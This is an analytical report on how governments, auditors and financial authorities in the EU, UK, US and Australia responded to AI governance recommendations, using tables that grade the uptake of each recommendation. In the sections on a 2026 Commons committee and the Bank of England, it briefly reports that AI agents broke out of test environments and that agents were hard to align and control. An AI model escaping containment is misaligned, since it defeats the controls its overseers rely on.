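Critics see a loss of protection for the people the Act was written for. More than 120 civil-society organisations called the wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. An applicant whom a biased program rejects in 2027 can still sue under discrimination law, but the developer will have had no duty under the Act to check its data for that bias. The delay will also outlast December 2027 for some systems. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless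 their design changes significantly, so a company that sells its software before the new date may escape the rules for years. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.)

Draghi asked to wait until the drawbacks are understood, but another 16 months without the duties won't show what they cost or prevent. Casper and colleagues found the same flaw in demands for evidence before regulation. Trials with a few volunteer companies could show these effects if regulators published the results.

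The Omnibus was meant to lighten regulation, but it also strengthened parts of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading it as a broad pause, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gives a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Omnibus also adds two bans, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate material showing child sexual abuse. The bans were to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. In 2019, by contrast, the expert group could not agree to call any use of AI non-negotiable.

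## Parliamentary inquiries and government replies

An expert group usually reports to the government that appointed it, whereas a parliamentary committee is made up of legislators who choose their own subject. By convention, the British government publishes a reply to a committee's report within two months and responds to each recommendation, but it does not have to accept any of them.

An inquiry starts with terms of reference, which are the questions the committee wants answered, and an open call for written evidence. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the deadline for submissions as 25 November, which was five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

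Between January and December 2023, the committee questioned 33 witnesses in public hearings, including a school science teacher and the cabinet minister for technology.

After the hearings, the chair proposes a draft report and the members go through it paragraph by paragraph. Any member who objects can propose an amendment and force a vote, and the minutes record who voted which way. Ministers find it harder to dismiss a report that passed without such votes, because members of their own party agreed to it. The minutes in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) record no votes, but only five of the 11 members attended, all from the governing Conservative Party. They met on 23 May 2024, the day after the prime minister called a general election. The minutes therefore don't show whether the absent members agreed with the draft.

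Australian senators who disagree with a committee's majority can attach a dissenting report, so readers learn their reasons as well as their votes.

### What a reply commits ministers to

Ministers reply politely even when they reject a recommendation. Most of the wording below comes from the British government's January 2025 reply to the science committee.

| What ministers write | What they have committed to | Usual grade |
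|---|---|---|
| They note the recommendation | Nothing | Unanswered |
| They share the committee's view of the problem | Nothing, because they have agreed with the premise only | Unanswered |
| They agree and will consult shortly | A consultation, with no fixed date | Accepted without action |
| They will continue to explore options | Nothing anyone could check | Accepted without action |
| Work is already under way | Whatever they had planned before | Carried out in part, if the plan covers some of the request |
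| Existing regulators are best placed to act | No new powers or bodies | Rejected, if the committee asked for either |
| The details are commercially sensitive | No disclosure | Rejected |

"Unanswered" is a slightly loose description of the first two rows, since ministers did reply. But the replies avoided the recommendations, so the committee learned no more from them than it would have from no reply.

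A committee can also respond to a government reply, though it can do little more than put its disagreement on the record. In May 2024 Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords committee, wrote to the technology secretary about the government's reply to a report on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to Large Language Models report* summarises her complaint as a need for more action on copyright and competition. Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, replied two weeks later by pointing to policy statements the government had already published, and hoped these would reassure the committee.

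### How often committees get their way

The best-known attempt to measure the influence of Commons committees is *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London. They studied seven select committees from 1997 to 2010, including those on health, defence and the Treasury. They coded each recommendation by the size of the policy change involved and by how far the government's reply accepted or rejected it, then looked for evidence of how far the government had implemented it.

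The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. When a committee asked for a significant change in policy, it succeeded about a third of the time. The recommendations the government accepted may not all be the ones it implemented, because ministers can forget a promise or later adopt an idea they had rejected.

These rates are respectable for bodies that cannot compel anyone to act, but it is easy to read too much into them. A committee can raise its rate by recommending what ministers already plan to do, or by asking for less. The figures also come from a period when governments had little AI policy to change, so they are only a rough guide to the inquiries of the 2020s.

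Benton and Russell themselves warn that counting accepted recommendations misses indirect influence, some of which leaves no written trace. They also interviewed people involved in the committees' work and found that committees can draw attention to a neglected subject or assemble evidence that others use in debate. Officials may also take more care over a decision if they expect to defend it at a hearing.

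### The Commons science committee, 2022–2024

The science committee softened its call for AI legislation as its inquiry went on. In its interim report of August 2023, it urged the government to introduce an AI law in the next session of Parliament. The committee warned that other countries' laws would otherwise leave the UK behind, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation*. The Conservative government replied on 16 November, according to Bristows' *AI Governance Update*, and introduced no such law. By May 2024 the committee wanted the next government only to "stand ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing powers proved insufficient.

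A government can easily meet a recommendation that it stand ready to legislate. The committee seems to have seen this problem, because it also asked ministers to state what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether developments had met those criteria. These two requests were the more useful part of the recommendation, since anyone could have checked whether ministers had complied.

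The election brought in a Labour government, which replied on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. Its reply went further than the committee had asked. *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the government's promise of "highly targeted" legislation on the few companies that develop the most powerful systems. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) adds that a consultation would follow shortly. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, expected the consultation in spring 2025, but there was none that spring.

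The promise came from Labour's election manifesto, not from the committee. A minister repeated it in November 2024, in a debate recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024).

Whittaker counts 62 recommendations in the 2024 report, but the committee's numbered list mixes recommendations with observations. One item includes the remark that the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" is not new, which no minister can implement. These are the main requests that somebody could act on:

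| Recommendation of May 2024 | What the government did by late 2026 | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Be ready to pass an AI law if the existing approach falls short | Promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but passed none | Accepted without action |
| Publish an analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers | The previous government had agreed to do one. None appears to have come out | Accepted without action |
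| Give regulators far more than the £10 million announced, perhaps through a levy on industry | Promised funding and set up a Regulatory Innovation Office. There is no levy | Accepted without action |
| Say which models the AI Safety Institute tested before release, and what it found | Declined to publish many details, though the Institute has released results for some models | Carried out in part |
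| Name any developer that refused the Institute access | Treated such details as commercially sensitive | Rejected |
| Make all public bodies sponsored by departments record their use of algorithms from January 2025 | Required it of central departments and about 85 other bodies | Carried out in part |
| Make the creation of sexual deepfakes a crime if the bill then before Parliament fell | The bill fell, and a law of 2025 created the offence | Carried out |
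| Agree a licensing framework for copyrighted training data | Consulted, but agreed no framework | Accepted without action |

The grade for funding is provisional, because extra grants to individual regulators would raise it.

The deepfake offence had several advantages over the rest. The previous government had already drafted a version, the victims were easy to identify, and the offence needed no new regulator and placed no burden on the companies that build frontier models. A general AI law has none of these advantages, so its absence is consistent with Benton and Russell's finding that large changes succeed less often.

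The government did at least change its position on copyright. It had favoured a broad exception that would let developers train models on protected works unless the owners opted out. In May 2026 it confirmed that it no longer preferred this option, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Writers whose books are in the training data have therefore avoided a worse law, but they still have no framework for being paid.

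The exchange most relevant to frontier models was about the AI Safety Institute. The committee had heard that developers were not giving the Institute the access to unreleased models that they had reportedly agreed to at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and it wanted ministers to name those developers. The government offered to put the Institute on a statutory footing. Its stated purpose, as quoted by Wiggin, was to strengthen the Institute's role in "voluntary collaboration with AI developers". A statute of that kind would have secured the Institute's existence without giving it the power to demand access to models.

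Even that statute has not been passed. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still depended on companies' cooperation in late 2026. This dependence is awkward for a tester, because a company that dislikes its findings can withhold the next model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow louder.

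The committee's treatment of extreme risk has held up least well over time. It agreed with the government that existential risk was "high impact but low probability", and advised regulators to concentrate on present harms. It said the national security services, supported by the Institute, should be mainly responsible for extreme cases. This division of labour was sensible given the evidence in early 2024. The committee also said governments should discuss a response internationally if the danger grew, but it gave no test for deciding whether it had grown. It had criticised the government's policy on legislation for the same omission.

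### AI in financial services

The Commons Treasury Committee examined whether financial regulators were doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It opened its inquiry on 3 February 2025 and received 84 written submissions, plus correspondence from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee criticised the regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach in its report of 20 January 2026.

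HFW's *AI in financial services* lists the three main recommendations. Each has an addressee that can act without a new law and a result that an outsider can check:

| Recommendation | Who has to act | What would count as carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how existing rules apply to AI, and when senior managers answer for harm it causes | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct | Published guidance that covers both |
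| Run stress tests designed around AI | The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks | A completed test |
| Treat major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties | The Treasury | A formal designation of at least the major providers |

If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans, the manager responsible for lending might blame the technology department, which might blame the model's supplier. The existing regime already makes senior managers accountable for their areas, but they can't know how much checking of a bought-in model is enough until the FCA explains in guidance what it expects.

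Designation deals with a different failure, in which a supplier that many banks rely on breaks down. Designating a supplier would bring its services to the financial sector under the regulators' oversight. When the committee reported, the Treasury already had the power to designate suppliers but had not designated any.

The committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury agreed with the committee that the safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities for consumers and the economy. That view was not one of the committee's recommendations, so the Treasury's agreement with it is not graded.

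Each of the three recommendations requires a specific result, whether a document, a test or a designation, so none can rate higher than "accepted without action" on the replies alone. That rating is provisional, because the committee asked for the FCA's guidance by the end of 2026 and the regulator can reasonably take that long. The committee will at least be able to tell whether it has each result, whereas the science committee could not check whether the government was standing ready.

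### Australia's dedicated law

The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. It later moved the committee's deadline from September to 26 November, according to the Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The terms of reference, given in the Senate's *Introduction and background*, cover opportunities as well as harms such as bias, discrimination and error.

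The committee's 222-page report contained 13 recommendations. The main one was a new economy-wide law to regulate high-risk uses of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Legislators would define high risk by principles and add an open-ended list of examples. The list would give businesses some certainty, and the principles would cover uses that nobody had foreseen.

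The committee also wanted that list to include general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These models fit the list poorly because they have no single use, as the EU had found with its AI Act. If the law treated every use of such a model as high-risk, correcting a student's spelling would carry the same duties as assessing a claim for disability benefits.

Two opposition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. Their *Dissenting report* called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted a framework that would protect cybersecurity, intellectual property and democratic institutions without infringing on AI's potential benefits, including for jobs. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock made additional comments, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). *Additional comments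 from Senator David Pocock* cites testimony from the electoral commissioner and from the head of the Good Ancestors Project, a charity that campaigns on AI risk.

The committee had good reason to expect the government to accept its recommendations. A senator from the governing Labor Party chaired it, and in September 2024 the government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. But in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until a review had established what existing law covered. The government's National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, relies on existing laws and regulators and contains no dedicated AI act, though it provides A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute.

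The main recommendation is therefore graded "rejected". Government policy ended up closer to the dissenters' position than to the majority's, though the Productivity Commission's advice and the wish to attract investment explain the change better than the dissent does. The Safety Institute can study the risks of frontier models, but it is no substitute for the law because it gives no new rights to people harmed by high-risk systems.

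Creators did somewhat better, because in October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, which keeps the existing requirement to ask permission. The International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI* highlights the committee report's description of unlicensed training as "unprecedented theft". The senators had also wanted developers to license and pay for the works they use, and the government's decision does not by itself make them do so.

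### Ten gaps in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reported on frontier AI, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that the most capable models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". Two and a half years earlier, the science committee had thought it enough to be ready to legislate.

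The new report identifies ten gaps in British governance. Nobody has defined the harms or the acceptable risks, the state has no statutory power to access a model, and developers' safety claims lack independent verification. Four more gaps concern controls on training and on the models companies use internally, safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to stop a model. The remaining three concern safeguards for irreversible releases, liability and redress, and protection for whistleblowers.

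Britain can require any company that sells a model to British customers to report incidents, much as California already does. Controls on training would be harder to impose because most frontier developers train their models abroad. A British power to stop a model could keep it off the British market, but would not prevent an American company from using it internally. Such controls would still matter for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

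The government's reply is due by convention in January 2027, so its uptake of the recommendations cannot be assessed yet. However, ministers had already acted on some risks. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures together with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, writes that they include changes to legislation and a new incident response.

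The announcement came five weeks before the committee's report, so ministers were not answering its recommendations. They may have wanted something to show a committee that was about to criticise them, a kind of influence that Benton and Russell say a count would miss. The summer's breaches are a simpler explanation, and would have pushed ministers to act even without parliamentary scrutiny.

The committee's first gap may be the hardest to close. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Until ministers settle this, an official with a new power to stop a model would have no agreed standard for when to use it.

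## Auditors and financial authorities

Auditors check whether public bodies follow the rules and get results for their money. Financial authorities, such as central banks, look for weaknesses that could spread from one firm to the whole economy. Both keep returning to the same subjects, whereas a parliamentary committee usually moves on once ministers have replied. Both have published several reviews of AI since 2023, so readers can see what became of their earlier advice.

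### How American auditors close a recommendation

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 civilian agencies. One of its recommendations was that the Secretary of Labor update the department's "AI use case inventory" to include "all the required information." A December 2020 presidential order requires agencies to publish a list of their use cases, which are applications of AI to particular problems. An auditor can check the list to see whether the department has completed it.

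An agency reviewed by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sees a draft of the report and says whether it agrees with the recommendations. GAO then lists each recommendation publicly as open, and the agency has 180 days to report in a letter what it has done. GAO also asks for documents to support the agency's account. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its AI inventory but didn't send a copy, so the recommendation stayed open. The Department of Homeland Security did send its inventory, and GAO found gaps in it.

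GAO's public list mainly separates open recommendations from closed ones. These six show how its entries, as they stood in mid-2024, translate into grades of uptake:

| Recommendation | Agency's reply | What GAO had seen | GAO's status | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation: plan how to regulate AI in its field | Agreed | The plan | Closed | Carried out |
| Budget office: publish a timetable for AI guidance | Disagreed | An executive order with deadlines | Closed | Carried out |
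| Personnel office: create a job category for AI staff and forecast numbers | Partly agreed | The forecast only | Open | Carried out in part |
| Environmental Protection Agency: complete the inventory | Agreed | No copy | Open | Accepted without action |
| White House science office: tell agencies which of them must plan for regulating AI | Disagreed | Nothing | Open | Rejected |
| Labor: complete the inventory | Took no position | Nothing | Open | Unanswered |

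The budget office had disagreed with the recommendation on its timetable, but GAO closed it because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the deadlines. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, yet six months later GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented. The measures behind a closed recommendation may therefore no longer be in effect.

### Four out of 35

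The 2023 review made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen were for agencies to correct their inventories, and ten were for agencies to check each of their AI applications against the 2020 order and retire those that failed. The rest concerned guidance, staffing and agencies' plans for regulating AI. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented a total of four recommendations and the other 16 had implemented none, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The public list still shows the same four as closed, but its newest notes on the others date from August 2024, so some agencies may have done more than the list shows.

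Agencies had implemented four of the AI review's recommendations, or 11%, after 19 months. The government-wide rate for GAO recommendations is 77%, according to a letter to NASA quoted by NASA Watch, but GAO calculates that rate five years after making a recommendation, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The AI review will reach the five-year mark in December 2028. Rates also vary by agency and subject. Legis1 gives the Defense Department's rate as 67%, and GAO (2026) reports that agencies have implemented about 84% of more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010.

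The AI figure will probably rise, but not to 100%. One of the 19 agencies was USAID, which the State Department absorbed in 2025, so it can no longer complete its inventory as GAO asked. GAO can close such a recommendation as no longer valid. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that GAO did this with eight of the 37 recommendations it had marked as priorities for the budget office in 2024. The office had implemented 11, and GAO took five others off the priority list. A count of closed recommendations can therefore overstate what agencies have done.

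Correcting an agency's AI inventory matters because Congress and the public can't question the use of a system they have never heard of. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the tax agency's inventory grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but still omitted some, including AI tools that officials said they had contracted to help build criminal cases. A system for spotting insider threats was added more than two and a half years after work on it began. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the agency would benefit. The tax agency agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, though one of its research units had just lost 63 people who worked on AI.

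The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. Its later inventory listed only seven uses, all in early development, so the agency probably had little to disclose in the missing years. But it had ignored a legal duty for four years, and the main consequence was a critical report.

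### When an agency does nothing

GAO cannot order an agency to act, but it can write to the agency's head about the most important open recommendations, as it has done since 2015, and ask Congress to step in. GAO has made more than 1,150 such requests to Congress since 2000. Nearly 80% have closed and 277 were open in April 2026, according to GAO.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, recommends that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to implement earlier recommendations on AI. It also calls on the department's chief AI officer to find the staff needed to oversee the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for this oversight had filled three of its ten posts by February, a month after the Pentagon adopted a strategy of developing AI faster. The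 office had 378 reported uses of AI to oversee.

GAO's recommendations are easier to accept when they cost little to carry out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that four agencies change their policies so that officials record what they learn from buying AI, such as which contract terms protect the government's data. Without such records, one agency could repeat another's mistakes. All four agencies agreed to the recommendations.

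### Britain's two bodies and the EU's auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates, makes recommendations and keeps the list of them itself. In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO) investigates, and the Public Accounts Committee, made up of MPs, questions senior officials about the findings and adds its own recommendations. The government responds to the committee in a Treasury minute, giving a target date for each recommendation it accepts, and later publishes progress reports.

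The NAO's review of March 2024, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, found that 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, and that 70% were piloting or planning it. A year later the Public Accounts Committee reported on the obstacles to using AI in government. About 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, and 21 of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs. By January 2025 departments had published only 33 records of the algorithms they used, although they were already required to publish them. The science committee had wanted to extend that requirement to more public bodies.

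British officials have to explain themselves in public to MPs who have read the audit, which presumably makes it harder to give a vague answer. The weakness is that the government reports on its own progress. Following up through GAO's list is slow, but the auditors decide when to close an item.

The European Court of Auditors examines how the EU spends its money. Its May 2024 special report was mostly about AI investment rather than safety. It found that the European Commission and the member states had coordinated their AI measures poorly, and that the EU had fallen further behind the United States in AI investment between 2018 and 2020. The report recommended that the Commission reconsider its investment target and agree with member states on what each would contribute.

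In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. That covers the larger sum but not the agreement on shares, so "carried out in part" is a fair provisional grade. The plan was also largely a response to concern about American and Chinese spending, which the Commission knew about independently of the audit. The Court normally follows up its recommendations after three years, so a follow-up to this report would be due in 2027.

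### What a clean audit can miss

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all 13 AI management and hiring requirements that GAO selected from Biden's executive order. Trump revoked the order four months later. The audit was accurate, but agencies' compliance did not keep the policy in place, and GAO had not assessed whether the requirements it selected were the most important ones.

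British law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a policy. The US Government Accountability Office has more freedom, though much depends on what Congress asks it to examine. But an audit that checked only compliance with Executive Order 14409, the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026, could find that officials had met every deadline and still not examine whether hacking is the only danger worth testing for.

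### How AI could spread financial trouble

Financial authorities can investigate before anyone breaks a rule. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), based in Basel, coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding on them. In November 2024 it published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The accompanying press release, *FSB assesses the financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, lists dependence on outside suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk and model risk (the danger of relying on a faulty model) as weaknesses that AI could amplify. The FSB was also concerned about fraud and disinformation.

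The examples in this table are invented, but they follow those concerns:

| Channel | How trouble could spread | What a supervisor would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models | Many banks judge borrowers with the same model. It misreads a recession, and they all refuse the same firms | Which model each bank uses, and for which decisions |
| Few suppliers | One cloud company fails for a day, and dozens of banks cannot make payments | Who supplies the suppliers, and how fast a bank could switch |
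| Correlated trading | Trading systems read the same news in the same way and sell. The falling price makes others sell too | How similarly the systems behave in a crisis |
| Cyberattack | An attacker uses AI to find a flaw in software that most banks run | Which software firms share, and how quickly they repair it |
| Fraud | A fake video shows a bank's chief executive admitting huge losses, and customers withdraw their money | How often fakes cause withdrawals or losses |

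None of these channels is new. In the crash of October 1987, automatic selling programs pushed falling prices down further. It is more useful to ask how much risk AI adds, the marginal risk that Casado wanted regulators to understand first. AI could make trading much more correlated, because systems from different companies may behave alike if their developers trained them on much the same data. Regulators would miss this risk if they only counted suppliers.

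The FSB judged that existing financial rules covered many of the weaknesses and might need extending, but it did not think a new rulebook was needed. Slides by Oezcan (2025), of the FSB secretariat, describe the growing adoption of AI as "not yet transformational". If banks mostly use AI to summarise documents, a faulty model will inconvenience staff but won't cause a financial crisis. The risk could grow quickly once AI agents start moving money.

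### What the authorities cannot see

The FSB followed up on the data gaps found in the 2024 report with another report on 10 October 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025), the FSB surveyed its members on how they monitor AI, interviewed some of them, and consulted other interested parties. This method shows what authorities are doing, but it can't supply facts about banks that the authorities lack.

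Financial Stability Board (2025) advises authorities on what to monitor, and describes a set of direct and proxy indicators. A direct indicator might be the number of banks that use AI to approve loans, and a proxy might be their spending on AI services. For suppliers, the FSB uses three tests: criticality (how much an important service depends on the supplier), concentration (how many firms depend on the same supplier), and substitutability (how easily they could replace it). A popular translation tool would score high on concentration and low on criticality, since a bank can manage for a week without it.

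The report found authorities still at an "early stage". It described dependence on suppliers, market correlations, cyber risk and the governance of models as "particularly difficult to monitor", according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The FSB had listed nearly the same weaknesses a year before, so authorities were struggling to monitor risks they were already worried about.

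Central Banking's *FSB urges tighter oversight of AI adoption in finance* reports that authorities define AI differently and ask firms for different information. If one country counts every statistical model as AI and another counts only chatbots, their totals can't be meaningfully combined. American auditors found the same problem at the tax agency. Federal guidance called for agencies to list all regression models, a basic statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024, so an agency's inventory could shrink even if it still used all the same systems.

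The supply of AI had also changed in a year. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) mentions more competition in hardware and new companies with more flexible products, which should make suppliers easier to replace. But global technology companies had taken control of more parts of the supply chain, so a bank choosing among five models might find that they all run on the same company's cloud.

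### The Bank of England, from April 2025 to November 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for identifying and reducing risks to the whole British financial system. Its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* is about AI. The report examines much the same channels of risk as the FSB: AI in banks' decisions, AI in trading, dependence on suppliers and cyberattacks.

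By December 2025, the Bank of England was warning of a "sharp correction" in the value of large technology companies and had found share prices "particularly stretched" at those focused on AI, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

The Treasury Committee's accusation of a "wait-and-see" approach came the following month. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected it on behalf of the Bank of England, where she is deputy governor for financial stability. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority ran a fourth survey of how British financial firms use AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), the sort of monitoring the FSB had recommended. But an authority can run surveys while still waiting to act, so the dispute was partly about whether gathering information counts as action.

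In July 2026 the Bank also warned about heavy borrowing by AI companies and by investors who buy shares on credit, and said that AI was making banks more vulnerable to cyberattack, according to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. In August its governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance officials that frontier models could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to repeat on a large scale, according to Slashdot's summary of the letter, *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). Bailey also chairs the FSB, so the FSB's agreement with the Bank is not independent confirmation.

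The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November was the first in the series after the summer's breaches became public. The committee wrote that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It also considered what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to one another, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If a payment agent at one bank held back money because a rival's agent had done so, a shortage of cash could spread before any person noticed.

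The clearest decisions that accompanied these warnings loosened the requirements for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. In December 2025 the committee lowered its benchmark for capital from 14% to 13% of banks' risk-weighted assets. In November 2026 it kept the 13% benchmark and planned to lower some minimum requirements, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The Bank's reasons are that British banks have proved resilient and that lending supports growth. More capital would also do little about a cyberattack, since it can cover losses but can't restart a payment system. But it would help if many borrowers defaulted together, and the Bank says that several risks have become more likely to strike at the same time.

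### Using AI and paying for it

The November report covers two kinds of risk that are easy to confuse. A bank that uses AI can suffer from a faulty model, an attack or a supplier's breakdown. An investor who finances AI can lose money without ever using it. For example, a pension fund that holds a data-centre company's bonds is exposed to the second risk but perhaps hardly at all to the first.

The Bank of England expects bond issues by the biggest cloud companies to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the same company's chips. This raises the chip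 company's sales before any outside customer has paid for anything, and if those customers never come, the chip company loses both its investment and the sales.

The two dangers can arise from opposite outcomes. Lenders lose money if AI earns less than investors expect, perhaps because businesses adopt it slowly. The risks of using AI grow if it succeeds, because banks then let it make more decisions and attackers get better tools. A supervisor who planned for only one outcome would be unprepared for the other danger. Both dangers also involve the same few companies, because the large cloud providers borrow heavily and supply services that banks depend on.

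The Bank's remit covers both, but only as far as they threaten the financial system. Its committee can press banks to prepare for an attack by an escaped agent, but it has no say over how OpenAI trains or contains its agents. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would fall outside its remit until an outbreak affected the markets. If the Treasury designated an AI company as a critical third party, regulators could ask how quickly its service to banks would recover from a fault, but not whether the company should have released the model.

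## Monitoring by the OECD, the G7 and UNESCO

British regulators can make a bank hold more capital. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, can't make a government or a company do anything about AI. Nor can the G7, a forum of seven large economies and the EU, or UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. They have to rely on persuasion, which works in steps:

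| Step | How it should work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed principles | Governments commit in public to the same aims | The wording is so loose that nobody has to change anything |
| Self-reporting | Companies or ministries describe what they do | The worst performers stay away, and the others choose what to tell |
| Published comparison | Outsiders can see who is behind | The answers cover different things, or companies leave because they fear a ranking |
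| Peer pressure | Those who look bad improve, to protect their reputation or win customers | The people whose opinion matters never read the reports |

### The OECD's priorities

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. It now publishes an index of countries' progress in implementing them. A country's score on any such index depends on what the index counts, and a government that wants a better score may find it easier to publish a strategy than to enforce a law.

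In November 2024 the OECD also tried to establish which problems governments should deal with first. Its report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), draws on a group of about 70 experts, according to PPC Land's *OECD Expert Group maps future AI landscape*. The OECD surveyed the group in 2023. The experts identified and prioritised more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy measures, according to an OECD meeting summary (2025). The report presents ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy measures as priorities.

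The priority benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity and better forecasting. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that damage democracy, concentration of power, and accidents in critical systems. The policy priorities include clearer liability rules, "red lines" for AI, and more investment in safety.

The OECD's top ten reflects the judgement of the people it invited, and another group might have chosen differently. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, judging probability and severity separately. The five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm by 2030 included cyberattacks and weapons, concentration of power, and false information, all of which have close counterparts on the OECD's list. This overlap is decent support for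 the list, although experts on AI risk read much the same research and may share blind spots.

The OECD addressed its priorities to governments in general, so no particular minister had to reply and uptake cannot be graded. The European Commission moved in the opposite direction in February 2025, when it announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability, three months after the OECD had called for clearer liability rules.

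### A common form for AI incidents

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries and industries can be compared. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, approved it in December 2024.

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the idea of a shared form for reporting incidents with the case of scammers who used a fake Brad Pitt to deceive a woman. A bank might record such a case as payment fraud, the police as deception and a social network as impersonation. Someone combining these records would not know that all three describe the same incident, or that it involved AI. With a shared form, an official could count similar cases and see whether they are increasing.

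Countries may adjust the form to fit their own laws. This makes the form easier to adopt, but it also restores some of the differences it was meant to remove.

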